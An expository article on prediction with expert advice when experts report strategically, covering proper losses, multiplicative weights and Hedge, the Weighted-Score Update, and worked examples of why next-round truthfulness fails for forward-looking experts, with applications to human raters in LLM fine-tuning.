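# Myopic and Forward-Looking Strategic Experts in Repeated Online Learning

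## Strategic experts, their weights and their time horizons

Prediction with expert advice is a standard problem in online learning, the part of machine learning in which an algorithm makes repeated predictions and adjusts after each result. The algorithm has no knowledge of the subject, so it relies on a group of experts, who may be people or programs, and gives more weight to those whose forecasts have been accurate. The classical theory takes the forecasts as given. Newer research examines experts who want more weight and so may report something other than what they believe. How such experts behave depends a good deal on how far ahead they look.

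Suppose five people rate the output of a language model. In each cycle, the model writes pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and each rater states the probability that the first summary in each pair is the better one. The developer takes a weighted average of the raters' probabilities and retrains the model on the averages. The developer then learns from customers' experience with the retrained model which summary in each pair they prefer, and cuts each rater's weight in proportion to her error. The next cycle starts from the new weights. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) simulated this arrangement with five raters, 50 pairs per cycle and 100 cycles, using randomly generated preferences. More accurate raters came to have larger weights.

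A rater's weight in this scheme is her influence over the model, so she has a reason to protect it. The scheme also needs a way to check her judgments. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the scheme to navigation apps, where drivers judge whether a route is congested between, for example, 5:20 and 5:40 p.m., and delayed readings from detectors in the road surface show who was right. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check, but the theory below assumes one throughout.

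### The protocol

In the classical model an expert has only a forecast. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, split it into a private belief and a public report, and later work keeps the split. (Bayarri and DeGroot had studied in 1989 how an expert should answer someone who reweights her after each forecast, but without any guarantee on the quality of the combined predictions.) There are N experts and T rounds, and each round runs as follows:

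1. Each expert forms a belief b, the probability she gives to the event.
2. She sends the algorithm a report p, which may differ from b.
3. The algorithm issues its own forecast. It either picks one expert at random and repeats her report, or takes a weighted average of all the reports.
4. The outcome, 1 or 0, becomes known. A loss function ℓ then assigns a penalty to the algorithm's forecast and to each report.
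5. The algorithm computes new weights from the losses.

An expert's share, written π, is her chance of selection in step 3, or her weight in the average. The choice between selecting and averaging affects accuracy. If five raters with equal shares report 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the outcome is 1, a randomly selected report has an expected squared error of 0.252, while their average, 0.56, has a squared error of 0.194. The choice does not affect incentives, because π measures an expert's influence either way.

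The protocol as listed assumes full information, meaning that the algorithm receives every expert's report. Under bandit feedback, it receives only the selected expert's report and must use that to compute the new weights.

### Regret, and what to measure it against

Performance is usually measured by regret, which is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round approaches zero. With honest experts, standard algorithms keep regret to the order of √(T ln N).

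When experts are dishonest, the same guarantee can hold and still be nearly worthless. Roughgarden and Schrijvers construct a case with two experts and absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome. One expert always reports 0 and the other always reports 1. The algorithm must answer 0 or 1 without randomising, and the outcomes are chosen so that it is wrong every time, for a total loss of T. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better one has a reported loss of at most T/2. If each expert was certain whenever she was right and barely on the wrong side of one half whenever she was wrong, the better expert's beliefs would have a loss of about one half per error, or at most about T/4 in total. The algorithm's loss is then about twice that of the best reports and four times that of the best beliefs, and the extra factor of two arises because the experts did not report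 their uncertainty.

Belief regret is the algorithm's total loss, computed from the forecasts it actually issued, minus the total loss the best expert would have had if judged by her beliefs. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, call this strategic regret and note that it can be higher or lower than ordinary regret. The two are equal when every expert is honest, which is why much of the literature tries to secure honesty first and then apply the classical bounds.

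### Proper losses and multiplicative weights

Securing honesty starts with the loss function. A loss is proper if an expert who wants a low expected loss can do no better than report her belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper. Take an expert with belief b who reports p. She expects to pay (1 − p)² with probability b and p² with probability 1 − b, and the sum simplifies:

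b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when p = b. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

Absolute loss fails the test. The same expert's expected loss is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1, so she reports 1 instead of her true belief of 0.7. This rounding produced the factor of four above. Absolute loss is also used in practice. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found that the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error.

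The standard way to turn losses into weights is the multiplicative weights update. Every expert starts with a raw weight w of 1, and after each round the algorithm replaces it:

new w = w × (1 − ηℓ)

The step size η, a small positive number, controls how much the weights change in one round. A similar algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓ) instead, which is nearly the same factor when η is small.

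Because the first version is linear in the loss, expected raw weight is highest when expected loss is lowest. So with squared error, an expert who wants to maximize expected raw weight in the next round should report honestly, as Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved. For example, with a starting raw weight of 1 and a step size of 0.5, an expert who believes 0.7 expects a raw weight of 0.895 after reporting 0.7 and 0.85 after reporting 1. Under Hedge, honest reporting is only approximately optimal because the expected value of an exponential depends on more than the expected loss, but the incentive to misreport is slight when the step size is small.

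Should an expert want raw weight, though? Freeman and colleagues argue that she should not. Doubling the raw weight of all five raters would leave the training labels exactly as they were, so nobody's influence would have changed. What counts is the share, a rater's raw weight divided by the total. (The 2024 model of Hao and Duan nevertheless has raters maximise the sum of their raw weights.) Take the five reports from before, with a step size of 0.5 and an outcome of 1:

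| Report | Squared error | New raw weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 22.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.955 | 21.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.920 | 21.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.820 | 18.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.680 | 15.6% |

The raw weights add up to 4.37. If the outcome had been 0, they would have added up to 4.07, and each unit of raw weight would have given a larger share. Even this small difference undermines the argument for honesty, because the divisor varies with the outcome and the expert's own report, so the report that maximises expected raw weight need not maximise expected share. Freeman and colleagues devised update rules that remove this distortion for experts who care only about the next round.

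### What an expert wants, and when

Caring only about the next round is one attitude among many. To cover the others, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, introduced a general payoff, which Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, adopt. In round t, an expert attaches a value c(t, s) to selection in each later round s. The values cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive. She then wants to maximise the expected value of

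c(t, t+1) π(t+1) + c(t, t+2) π(t+2) + … + c(t, T+1) π(T+1)

The sum runs to T+1 because the algorithm makes one extra selection after the last outcome. This selection does not count towards regret, but it gives an expert reporting in round T something to gain or lose.

Particular kinds of expert come from particular choices of c. With four rounds, and so a final selection in round 5, they look like this:

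| Expert | Values held in round 1, for rounds 2, 3, 4, 5 | Values held in round 3, for rounds 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Single-target, aiming at round 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Final-selection | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Discounted, δ = 0.9 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | 0.9, 0.81 |
| Counts every selection alike | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The myopic expert looks one round ahead. The final-selection expert aims to be selected at the end, like a contestant for a prize awarded after the last event. The discounted expert multiplies a payoff by the discount factor δ for every round of delay, so c(t, s) = δ^(s − t). The closer δ is to 1, the more patient the expert.

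The definition allows an expert's value for a given round to change over time. In round 1 the myopic expert places no value on selection in round 4, but by round 3 she cares about nothing else. A plan she made in round 1 for her report in round 3 would therefore be a poor guide to what she will actually report. Frongillo and colleagues deliberately allow such time-inconsistent preferences, and call preferences consistent only if the value of each round s never changes. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary. The discounted expert fails it because her value for round 5 rises from 0.66 to 0.81 as the round approaches. But all her remaining values rise by the same factor, and scaling a payoff by a constant changes no decision, so she still sticks to her plan.

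A designer rarely knows which of these experts she is dealing with, but Komiyama and colleagues point out that she need only check single-target experts, who value selection in just one later round, rather than every possible set of values. Suppose that honest reporting maximises an expert's chance of selection in each later round taken separately. Then the same honest reports maximise every term of the payoff and, with nonnegative values, the sum. The converse also holds because a single-target expert is a forward-looking expert with all but one value set to zero. Truthfulness for every single target is therefore equivalent to truthfulness for every forward-looking expert, consistent or not, and Freeman and colleagues define forward-looking honesty this way, one target round at a time. A guarantee for myopic experts covers only targets one round ahead.

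### Grades of truthfulness

An algorithm is truthful if honestly reporting beliefs is always a best strategy for experts, and strictly truthful if it is the only best strategy. An algorithm that ignores all losses and always selects an expert uniformly at random is truthful, because no report can change its selections. It is not strictly truthful, since it gives experts no reason to be honest, and it learns nothing from their reports.

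Frongillo and colleagues use a looser standard, γ-approximate truthfulness. It requires every report further than γ from an expert's belief to be strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives the expert a higher expected payoff whatever the other experts do. It also requires at least one report to be undominated. With γ = 0.04, an expert who believes 0.7 will report between 0.66 and 0.74.

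This differs from the more common notion of approximate truthfulness, under which an expert gains little by lying. The common notion is easier to satisfy. If an algorithm selected an expert at random in 99 rounds out of 100 and followed the weights in the remaining one, the gain from lying would shrink a hundredfold, but the most profitable lie would be as large as before. Belief regret depends on the size of the lie. Moving a report by γ changes its squared error by at most 2γ, so reports within γ of the experts' beliefs add at most 2γT to the regret over T rounds, and an algorithm that makes γ small enough as T grows can still be no-regret.

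### What experts may believe about one another

All of these definitions refer to what an expert expects, which depends on what she thinks the other reports reveal. Papers make two assumptions about this.

Frongillo and colleagues assume that events are independent and that experts have immutable beliefs. An expert with immutable beliefs treats the other experts' reports as fixed numbers that carry no information about the outcome, so seeing them would not change her belief. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this assumption rules out. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and each forecaster receives a hint that is wrong 30% of the time. An honest forecaster reports 0.7 or 0.3, depending on her hint. Her average report is 0.58 if the event will happen and 0.42 if it will not, so another forecaster who knows this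 can learn from her reports and cannot treat them as constants.

A scoring rule may no longer guarantee honest reporting if its design ignores the correlation between other forecasters' reports and the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues consider paying one forecaster her accuracy score multiplied by another forecaster's report. She does best by reporting honestly if the other report is a constant. But suppose she thinks the other forecaster will report 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. She then earns nothing unless the event happens, so she should report 1 however likely she thinks the event is.

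The second assumption, belief independence, allows such correlation within a round but not between rounds. An expert may think that her colleagues know more than she does, or that they are better on some questions than on others. She may not learn anything from one round that changes her expectations for another. This excludes a driver who infers from a jam at 5:20 that the same road will be slow at 5:40, and a rater who watches a colleague do well for ten cycles and begins to trust him. Komiyama and colleagues use this assumption. A guarantee under it is the stronger of the two, since it covers every expert with immutable beliefs who regards the outcomes as independent.

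They also assume that all beliefs are fixed before round 1. This assumption seems harmless enough for forecasts of football games or elections. It fits the five raters less well, because their own earlier reports helped to train the model that produces the summaries they judge.

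## Rules that make honesty best for the next round

In the model of Roughgarden and Schrijvers, an expert wants to maximize her raw weight after the current round. The algorithm multiplies her current raw weight by a factor that depends on her report and the outcome, so she chooses the report with the highest expected factor. Honesty is therefore a best strategy exactly when the factor is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when she reports her true belief.

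The multiplicative weights factor, 1 − ηℓ, meets this condition for any proper loss because it is linear in the loss. With squared error, an expert with belief b who reports p expects a factor of

1 − ηb(1 − b) − η(p − b)²

and a misreport costs her η(p − b)² for each unit of raw weight she holds.

The factor in Hedge, exp(−ηℓ), is a convex curve, and under a convex curve an expert gains from variable losses. With squared error her two possible losses are (1 − p)² and p². They differ by |2p − 1|, so the gap widens as her report moves away from 0.5. Close to the honest report, a small exaggeration hardly raises her average loss, while the wider gap raises her expected factor. Hao and Duan prove that honesty fails here for every belief other than 0, 0.5 and 1. The best report solves

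ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + η(2p − 1)

With a step size of 0.5, an expert who believes 0.7 should report about 0.75, which raises her expected factor from 0.9040 to 0.9049. With a step size of 0.1, she should report about 0.709.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that a proper scoring rule keeps groups honest, but they define a group's interest in a peculiar way, as the sum of what each member expects for herself under her own belief. Take two experts with raw weights of 1 and beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, and a step size of 0.5. If both are honest, each expects a new raw weight of 0.955, and the expectations sum to 1.91. But one of the two is bound to be badly wrong, so the actual total will be 1.59 whatever happens. If both reported 0.5, it would always be 1.75. So two experts who could pool their weight would be sure to gain by agreeing to report 0.5.

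### When the designer cares about absolute loss

A designer who is judged by absolute loss can still get honest reports by computing the experts' weights from a different, proper score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use the spherical rule, which divides the probability p that the expert gave to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). They prove that an algorithm that must answer 0 or 1 without randomising then has a total loss of at most about 3.41 times that of the best expert's beliefs, plus a term that becomes negligible per round. The classical factor is 2 when experts are honest, but it can be 4 when they round their reports under the standard rule.

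No truthful rule of this kind achieves a factor of 2. A strictly proper score must reward a report of 0.5 more than the average of its rewards for a fully confident report when right and when wrong. Otherwise, an expert with a belief of 0.5 could score at least as well by pretending to be certain. An expert who always reports 0.5 therefore ends up with more weight than one who is always certain and right half the time, although their absolute losses are equal. Outcomes chosen to exploit this difference can make the algorithm follow the wrong expert for a long stretch. Randomising lowers the proven factor only to 2.62, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that no natural randomised algorithm can achieve vanishing regret for absolute loss.

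These are worst cases. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's simulations, ten experts switched at random between being well informed and badly informed. After 200,000 rounds, the total loss of the truthful rules was about 1.003 times that of the best expert, compared with 1.14 times for the standard rule with rounded reports. On data like these, honest reports mattered more than the choice among truthful rules.

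### Patient experts who want raw weight

Squared error and the linear factor keep even a patient expert honest, provided that she wants raw weight and regards the rounds as independent. An expert who starts with a raw weight of 1 has, after m rounds, the product of m factors, one per round. When the rounds are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values:

expected raw weight = [1 − ηb₁(1 − b₁) − η(p₁ − b₁)²] × … × [1 − ηbₘ(1 − bₘ) − η(pₘ − bₘ)²]

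Each bracket is positive and contains only one of her reports, so she maximises the product by setting every report equal to her belief. She cannot do better by reacting to earlier results. In the last round, her earlier factors multiply the final one by a positive number, so honesty is best whatever has happened. The expected value of the last factor then does not depend on what she did before, and the same argument applies to each earlier round in turn, back to the first.

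If an expert's belief is 0.7 in every round and the step size is 0.5, ten honest reports give her an expected raw weight of 0.895¹⁰, or about 0.33, while ten reports of 1 give her 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. Reporting 1 only in the first round lowers her expected raw weight in every later round by 5%. Honesty also maximises the expected value of any sum of her raw weights over future rounds, which is why models that give raters such a payoff can guarantee honesty over the whole horizon.

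The argument fails if the outcome of one round affects what an expert expects to earn later. Suppose a driver believes a road is jammed with probability 0.7, and cares about her raw weight after two rounds. If the road is jammed, she will know the answer to the next question for certain, and her next factor will be 1. If it is clear, the next question will be a coin toss, with an expected factor of 0.875. Raw weight is worth more to her after a jam, so her best report is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.875), or about 0.727, rather than 0.7.

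### Why the same factor fails for shares

Roughgarden and Schrijvers left open what would happen if experts cared about their weight relative to the others'. Freeman and colleagues regard relative weight as the realistic goal, partly because reputation is mostly relative. They show that multiplicative weights with squared error is no longer truthful when experts have this goal.

Their example has three experts, each with a raw weight of 1, and a step size of 0.5. The first expert believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.5, and both her rivals report 0. Each rival's raw weight falls to 0.5 if the outcome is 1 and stays at 1 if it is 0. If the first expert reports honestly, her raw weight becomes 0.875 in both cases.

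| Her report | Share if the outcome is 1 | Share if the outcome is 0 | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8750 / 1.8750 = 0.4667 | 0.8750 / 2.8750 = 0.3043 | 0.3855 |
| 0.53 | 0.8896 / 1.8896 = 0.4708 | 0.8596 / 2.8596 = 0.3006 | 0.3857 |

The expert does better by reporting 0.53 than by reporting honestly, and her best report is about 0.533. Starting from the honest report, an extra 0.01 of raw weight adds about 0.0028 to her share if the outcome is 1, when her rivals have done badly, but only 0.0024 if it is 0, so she shifts her report a little towards 1.

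The gain is tiny, and an expert would have trouble finding it. With only one rival reporting 0, extra raw weight raises her share more when the outcome is 0, so her best report drops to about 0.486. To tell in which direction to lie, she has to know how many rivals there are, what they will report and how much weight they hold. Freeman and colleagues count this as a drawback in itself, since experts who must study the algorithm and one another have less attention left for the question. Hedge is not exactly truthful for shares either, although Frongillo and colleagues show that it keeps worthwhile misreports small.

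### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues remove the distortion by updating shares directly, with no division by a total. Their rule, the Weighted-Score Update, starts every expert with a share of 1/N and then sets

new π = π × (1 − η(ℓ − L))

where L is the average loss of all the experts, weighted by their shares. An expert who does better than this average gains share, and one who does worse loses it. The gains and losses cancel, because the share-weighted average of ℓ − L is zero, so the new shares add up to 1 without any further adjustment. Freeman and colleagues keep the step size at or below 0.5, so no expert can lose more than half her share in a round.

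The expert's own loss appears twice in her new share, once directly and once inside L, where it has weight π. Together the two terms come to −ηπ(1 − π)ℓ. The rest of her new share depends on her old share and her rivals' losses, which her current report cannot change. Her expected next share is therefore highest when her expected loss is lowest, and with a proper loss that means reporting honestly. This holds even if her rivals' reports are correlated with the outcome, because the formula adds their losses to hers and never multiplies them together. With squared error, a misreport lowers her expected next share by exactly ηπ(1 − π)(p − b)². In the example with three experts, honesty now gives an expected share of 0.3611 and a report of 0.53 gives 0.3610.

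In *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, Zimmert and Marinov (2024) state the general principle that a rule is truthful for the next round if each expert's next share is a decreasing linear function of her own loss. They also show that replacing the exponential in Hedge with its linear approximation gives the Weighted-Score Update. Before the work on incentives, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007) used the same linear factor in an algorithm called Prod to obtain sharper regret bounds, in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*. In *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) note that the Weighted-Score Update coincides with a later relative of Prod when all experts have the same step size.

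The incentive is exact but can be very weak. Suppose five raters have equal shares and the step size is 0.127, the value given by the regret bound below for 100 rounds. A rater who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.8 lowers her expected share by about 0.0002. A small outside reason to misreport, such as wanting the model to favour her own taste, could outweigh that loss.

### Regret

Freeman and colleagues prove that the Weighted-Score Update has regret of at most 2√(T ln N). The proof is short. Write Lₜ for the best expert's loss in round t minus the weighted average loss. Her share after the last round is 1/N times the product of the factors 1 − ηLₜ, and like any share it cannot exceed 1. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x² when x is at most one half, gives

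0 ≥ −ln N − η ΣLₜ − η² ΣLₜ²

The sum of the Lₜ is minus the regret, and each Lₜ² is at most 1. Rearranging shows that the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT, which equals 2√(T ln N) when the step size η is √(ln N / T). The bound holds for random selection with any proper loss between 0 and 1, and for averaging the reports if the loss is also convex, as squared error is. Since honest experts report their beliefs, the bound also applies to belief regret.

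This bound grows at the same rate as the best possible guarantee for general losses with honest experts, but it is informative only after many rounds. For five raters and 100 rounds, it allows a regret of 25.4, or about 0.25 per round. Always forecasting 0.5 would achieve that anyway, because its squared error is 0.25 per round. After 10,000 rounds, the bound falls to 0.025 per round.

A designer who does not know T in advance can guess it, then double the guess and reset all shares to 1/N whenever the guess runs out. This multiplies the bound by about 3.4. It also makes a myopic expert indifferent in the round just before a reset, when her report cannot affect her next share.

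Freeman and colleagues compared the algorithms on forecasts submitted to a FiveThirtyEight contest for the 267 games in a National Football League season. Given the same reports, the Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as multiplicative weights, while Hedge did better than both. In theory, Hedge has an advantage with squared error because it can average the reports, which keeps regret to the order of ln N regardless of the number of rounds. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm can match that bound. Their comparison doesn't account for any loss Hedge would suffer if forecasters responded to its incentives.

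Under bandit feedback, honesty at first seemed to increase regret more. The algorithm sees only the selected expert's loss, so it estimates the losses by dividing hers by her chance of selection and counting the others' as zero. These estimates can be so large that the new shares fall below zero. Freeman and colleagues prevented this by mixing in some uniformly random selection, which raised their regret bound to the order of T^(2/3)(N ln N)^(1/3). Mortazavi and colleagues proved that this algorithm cannot beat T^(2/3) in the worst case, whatever its settings. Zimmert and Marinov then reduced each observed loss slightly, by more for experts with a small chance of selection, and brought the bound down to the order of √(TN ln N). The update is still linear in the loss, so the experts stay exactly honest for the next round, and regret grows at almost the same rate as it would without requiring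 honesty.

### What the guarantee covers

Fix any round t, any history of reports and outcomes, any reports by the other experts in that round, and any belief b. The guarantee is that, for every alternative report p,

expected π(t+1) after reporting b ≥ expected π(t+1) after reporting p

where the expectation treats the current outcome as 1 with probability b. An expert's past does not matter, so one who has lied for fifty rounds still does best to be honest in the fifty-first if she cares only about the fifty-second. Nor does she need to predict her rivals, because the inequality holds for anything they might report. It applies to one expert acting alone, however, and the only share in it is π(t+1). It places no condition on π(t+2) or any later share, and Freeman and colleagues give an example in which a small lie raises an expert's expected share two rounds ahead.

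## Why next-round honesty fails when experts look further ahead

Under the Weighted-Score Update, an honest report gives an expert the highest expected share in the next round. An expert who is aiming at a later round also wants share in the next one, since she carries it forward, but honesty may not be her best strategy because the value to her of an extra unit of share can depend on the outcome of the current round. Freeman and colleagues show this with an example that needs only two experts and two rounds of reports.

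### The counterexample

With two experts, the Weighted-Score Update simplifies to

new π = π + ηπ(1 − π) × (rival's loss − own loss)

Both experts start with a share of 0.5, and losses are squared errors. The first expert cares only about her share in round 3. Her beliefs are 0.7 in round 1 and 0.6 in round 2. Her rival reports 0.4 in round 1 and 0 in round 2.

Suppose she is honest in round 1:

| Outcome | Her probability | Her loss | Rival's loss | Her share in round 2 |
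|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.5 + 0.0675η |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.5 − 0.0825η |

On average, her share in round 2 is 0.5 + 0.0225η.

In round 2 she has no reason to lie, because the round she cares about is now the next one. She reports 0.6. If the outcome is 1, her loss is 0.84 smaller than her rival's, and if it is 0, her loss is 0.36 larger. Weighted by her belief, that is an expected advantage of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. An expert who enters round 2 with share π therefore expects to leave it with

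V(π) = π + 0.36ηπ(1 − π)

To get her expected share in round 3, average V over the two shares in the table. The average of π is 0.5 + 0.0225η. The average of π(1 − π) is 0.25 minus the average squared distance of her share from 0.5, which is 0.00523125η². Putting these together, honesty gives her

0.5 + 0.1125η − 0.00188325η³

Now suppose she reports 0.699 in round 1 instead of 0.7. A misreport of 0.001 raises her expected squared error by 0.001², or one millionth, and this lowers her expected share in round 2 by 0.00000025η. But her two possible shares are now slightly closer together, so the last term shrinks too:

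0.5 + 0.11249975η − 0.00187192η³

The second expression is larger than the first whenever η is above about 0.149. The algorithm allows step sizes up to 0.5, so lying benefits the expert over much of the allowed range.

These figures differ a little from the published ones. The paper has η² rather than η³ in the last term for honesty, and gives 0.112499944 as the linear coefficient for the lie, which leads to a threshold of 0.0703. These differences don't affect the theorem. Freeman and colleagues point out that a smaller lie, between 0.699 and 0.7, is enough at smaller step sizes, and that the bandit version of the algorithm fails in the same way.

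### Why share is worth more after a setback

V is the expert's continuation value, which is what her current share is worth when she includes what it will bring later. Her share after round 1 is linear in her loss, which is why honesty works for a myopic expert. But V is not linear in her share, because it contains the term π(1 − π). This term is largest when the two experts have equal shares, and small when she has either little share to build on or little left to win from her rival. So if she expects to do better than her rival in round 2, V is concave.

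This makes her behave like a risk-averse investor. With a step size of 0.5, entering round 2 with a guaranteed share of 0.5 is worth 0.5450 to her. An even chance of 0.6 or 0.4 has the same average but is worth only 0.5432. She would give up a little expected share in round 2 to make her share less variable.

Her report controls how variable it is. If she reports p and her rival reports q, the gap between her share after an outcome of 1 and her share after an outcome of 0 is

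2ηπ(1 − π)(p − q)

If she copied her rival, both would always have the same loss and her share would not change. The further her report is from his, the more her share depends on the outcome. A risk-averse expert therefore moves her report towards her rival's, in the example from 0.7 towards 0.4.

An expert who expects to do worse than her rival later has the opposite motive. Her continuation value curves upwards, so she gains from variability and should exaggerate her disagreement with him. Suppose the first expert has a belief of 0.6 in round 2 and thinks that her rival will know the answer. She then expects a loss of 0.24 in that round and expects him to lose nothing, so V becomes π − 0.24ηπ(1 − π). Her best report in round 1 is then about 0.015η² above 0.7.

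This second case cannot arise under Freeman and colleagues' definition, because that definition treats rivals' reports as fixed numbers. Against a fixed report q, an honest expert with belief b has an expected advantage of (b − q)² under squared error, and her expected advantage is never negative under any proper loss. She can expect to do worse than a rival only if she believes the rival's report will carry information about the outcome. Komiyama and colleagues assume belief independence, which permits this, so their definition of honesty has to deal with experts who want more risk as well as experts who want less.

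With three or more experts, an expert's incentives also depend on how the remaining weight is divided among her rivals. She gains share faster from rivals she expects to beat by a wide margin. If an outcome of 1 would shift weight from her strongest rival to her weakest, extra share is worth more to her after a 1, which pushes her report upwards. This effect is of the same order in η as the effect in the two-expert example and may reinforce or cancel the shading.

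### How large the best lie is

Freeman and colleagues exhibit a profitable lie but do not look for the best one. It follows from their example with a little algebra. Let the expert report 0.7 − s in round 1. The lie costs her 0.25ηs² in expected share. By making her share less variable, it also brings in about 0.01134η³s. The difference is greatest when

s ≈ 0.0227η²

and the gain is then about 0.00013η⁵. Any lie in the same direction of up to about twice this size still beats honesty.

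With the largest permitted step size, 0.5, her best report is about 0.694, and it raises her expected share in round 3 by about four millionths. With a step size of about 0.083, the value used in the regret bound for two experts and 100 rounds, her best report differs from her true belief by 0.00016, and the gain is about half a billionth. No human forecaster would notice an incentive this small.

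There is another way to find the best report, and it is more useful for other cases. Write V′₁ for the value of a little extra share after an outcome of 1, and V′₀ for its value after an outcome of 0. These are the slopes of the continuation value at the two shares she might have. Her best report is

p = bV′₁ / (bV′₁ + (1 − b)V′₀)

The expert's best report is her belief, reweighted by how much extra share would be worth to her after each outcome. In the example, with a step size of 0.5, extra share is worth about 2.7% more after a 0 than after a 1, so she gives a 0 that much more weight in her report. Frongillo and colleagues derive a formula of this form for a family of algorithms that includes Hedge.

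### Longer horizons

In the two-round example, the outcome of round 1 moves the expert's share by an amount of order η, and her continuation value has a curvature of order η. The size of her lie depends on the product of the two, so it is tiny, of order η². Over more rounds, the effect of a single outcome on her share has to stay small, but the curvature can grow, because each further round in which she expects to beat her rival increases it.

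A rough calculation shows how far this can go. It is a heuristic rather than a proved result, since it ignores luck in the later rounds. For two experts and a small step size, the best shading is approximately

b − p ≈ 2ηπ(1 − π) × b(1 − b) × (b − q) × C

where C is the curvature of the continuation value divided by its slope, counted as positive when V bends downwards. In the example C is 0.72η, and the formula gives back 0.0227η².

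Now suppose there are m later rounds, and that in each of them she expects a loss smaller than her rival's by an amount a. Her odds, π/(1 − π), then grow by a factor of about exp(ηa) per round. After m rounds they have grown by exp(c), where c = ηam, so that

V(π) ≈ π exp(c) / (1 − π + π exp(c))

At equal shares, this function has C = 4 tanh(c/2). For small c, C is about 2c, so the curvature at first grows in proportion to the number of rounds, then levels off at 4. Once ηam is around 1 or more, C no longer contains a factor of η and the shading is of order η.

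The table applies this to the original round 1, with beliefs of 0.7 against a report of 0.4, a step size of 0.1, and later rounds that all look like round 2.

| Later rounds before the target | Best report in round 1 | Gain in expected share at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6998 | about 1 billionth |
| 10 | 0.698 | about 120 billionths |
| 50 | 0.691 | about 1 millionth |
| 200 | 0.687 | about 10 billionths |

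As the number of rounds left increases, the expert's best lie grows and then settles at about 0.013. Her gain from lying rises nearly a thousandfold and then falls, because with 200 rounds left she expects to have nearly all the weight by the end whatever she says now. The size of the best lie is therefore a poor measure of an expert's incentive to tell it. For two experts with other beliefs and shares, the best lie under the same approximation is never larger than about 0.6η.

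### Is the update approximately truthful?

Freeman and colleagues describe the violations as "very small in our examples" and note that the expert gains "only a negligible amount". They expect the Weighted-Score Update to be a better choice in practice than their lottery-based algorithm, even for forward-looking experts. The lottery-based algorithm makes such experts exactly honest, but it had higher regret in their tests on football forecasts. However, they do not generalise from two rounds, and they leave open whether the update can sometimes produce larger incentives to misreport, or whether it can be shown to satisfy some approximate form of honesty.

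The question appears to still be open. Mortazavi and colleagues and Zimmert and Marinov both analyse related updates, but only for myopic experts. Komiyama and colleagues obtain exact honesty from a different kind of algorithm. Frongillo and colleagues come closest to an answer by showing that Hedge and similar algorithms keep worthwhile misreports to the order of η, which *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) restates as the order of 1/√T.

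A similar bound is plausible for the Weighted-Score Update because it is a first-order approximation to Hedge, and the heuristic above also suggests one. But the proof for Hedge does not directly apply. Under Hedge, an expert's final share depends only on each expert's total loss, so a report in round 1 matters only through what it adds to that expert's total. The order of the losses also matters under the Weighted-Score Update. A report in round 1 changes the expert's share, which changes the weighted average loss used to update everyone's share in round 2. A proof would have to account for these effects in every later round, with any number of rivals.

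If the heuristic is right, experts would gain little from lying when rounds are independent. A single lie would gain at most order η³. A contest between unequal experts stays undecided for on the order of 1/η rounds, so lying throughout would gain about η² in total. Freeman and colleagues ask mainly about such gains. A designer who worries about belief regret instead needs a limit on the size of the lies, which the heuristic suggests is of order η.

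### When one round changes the prospects for the next

So far we have assumed that an expert can learn nothing about other rounds from the outcome of one. Without that assumption, experts have another reason to lie, unrelated to curvature. It affects raw weights as well as shares, and it can be much stronger.

The driver in the previous section who overstated the chance of a jam had a reason of this kind. In general, let V₁ be what a unit of raw weight will be worth to an expert after an outcome of 1, and V₀ what it will be worth after an outcome of 0. With squared error and the multiplicative weights update, her expected payoff per unit of raw weight is

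bV₁[1 − η(1 − p)²] + (1 − b)V₀[1 − ηp²]

and the report that maximises it is

p = bV₁ / (bV₁ + (1 − b)V₀)

The formula is the same as before, but the two values now differ because the outcome changes the expert's prospects directly, rather than by moving her along a curved function.

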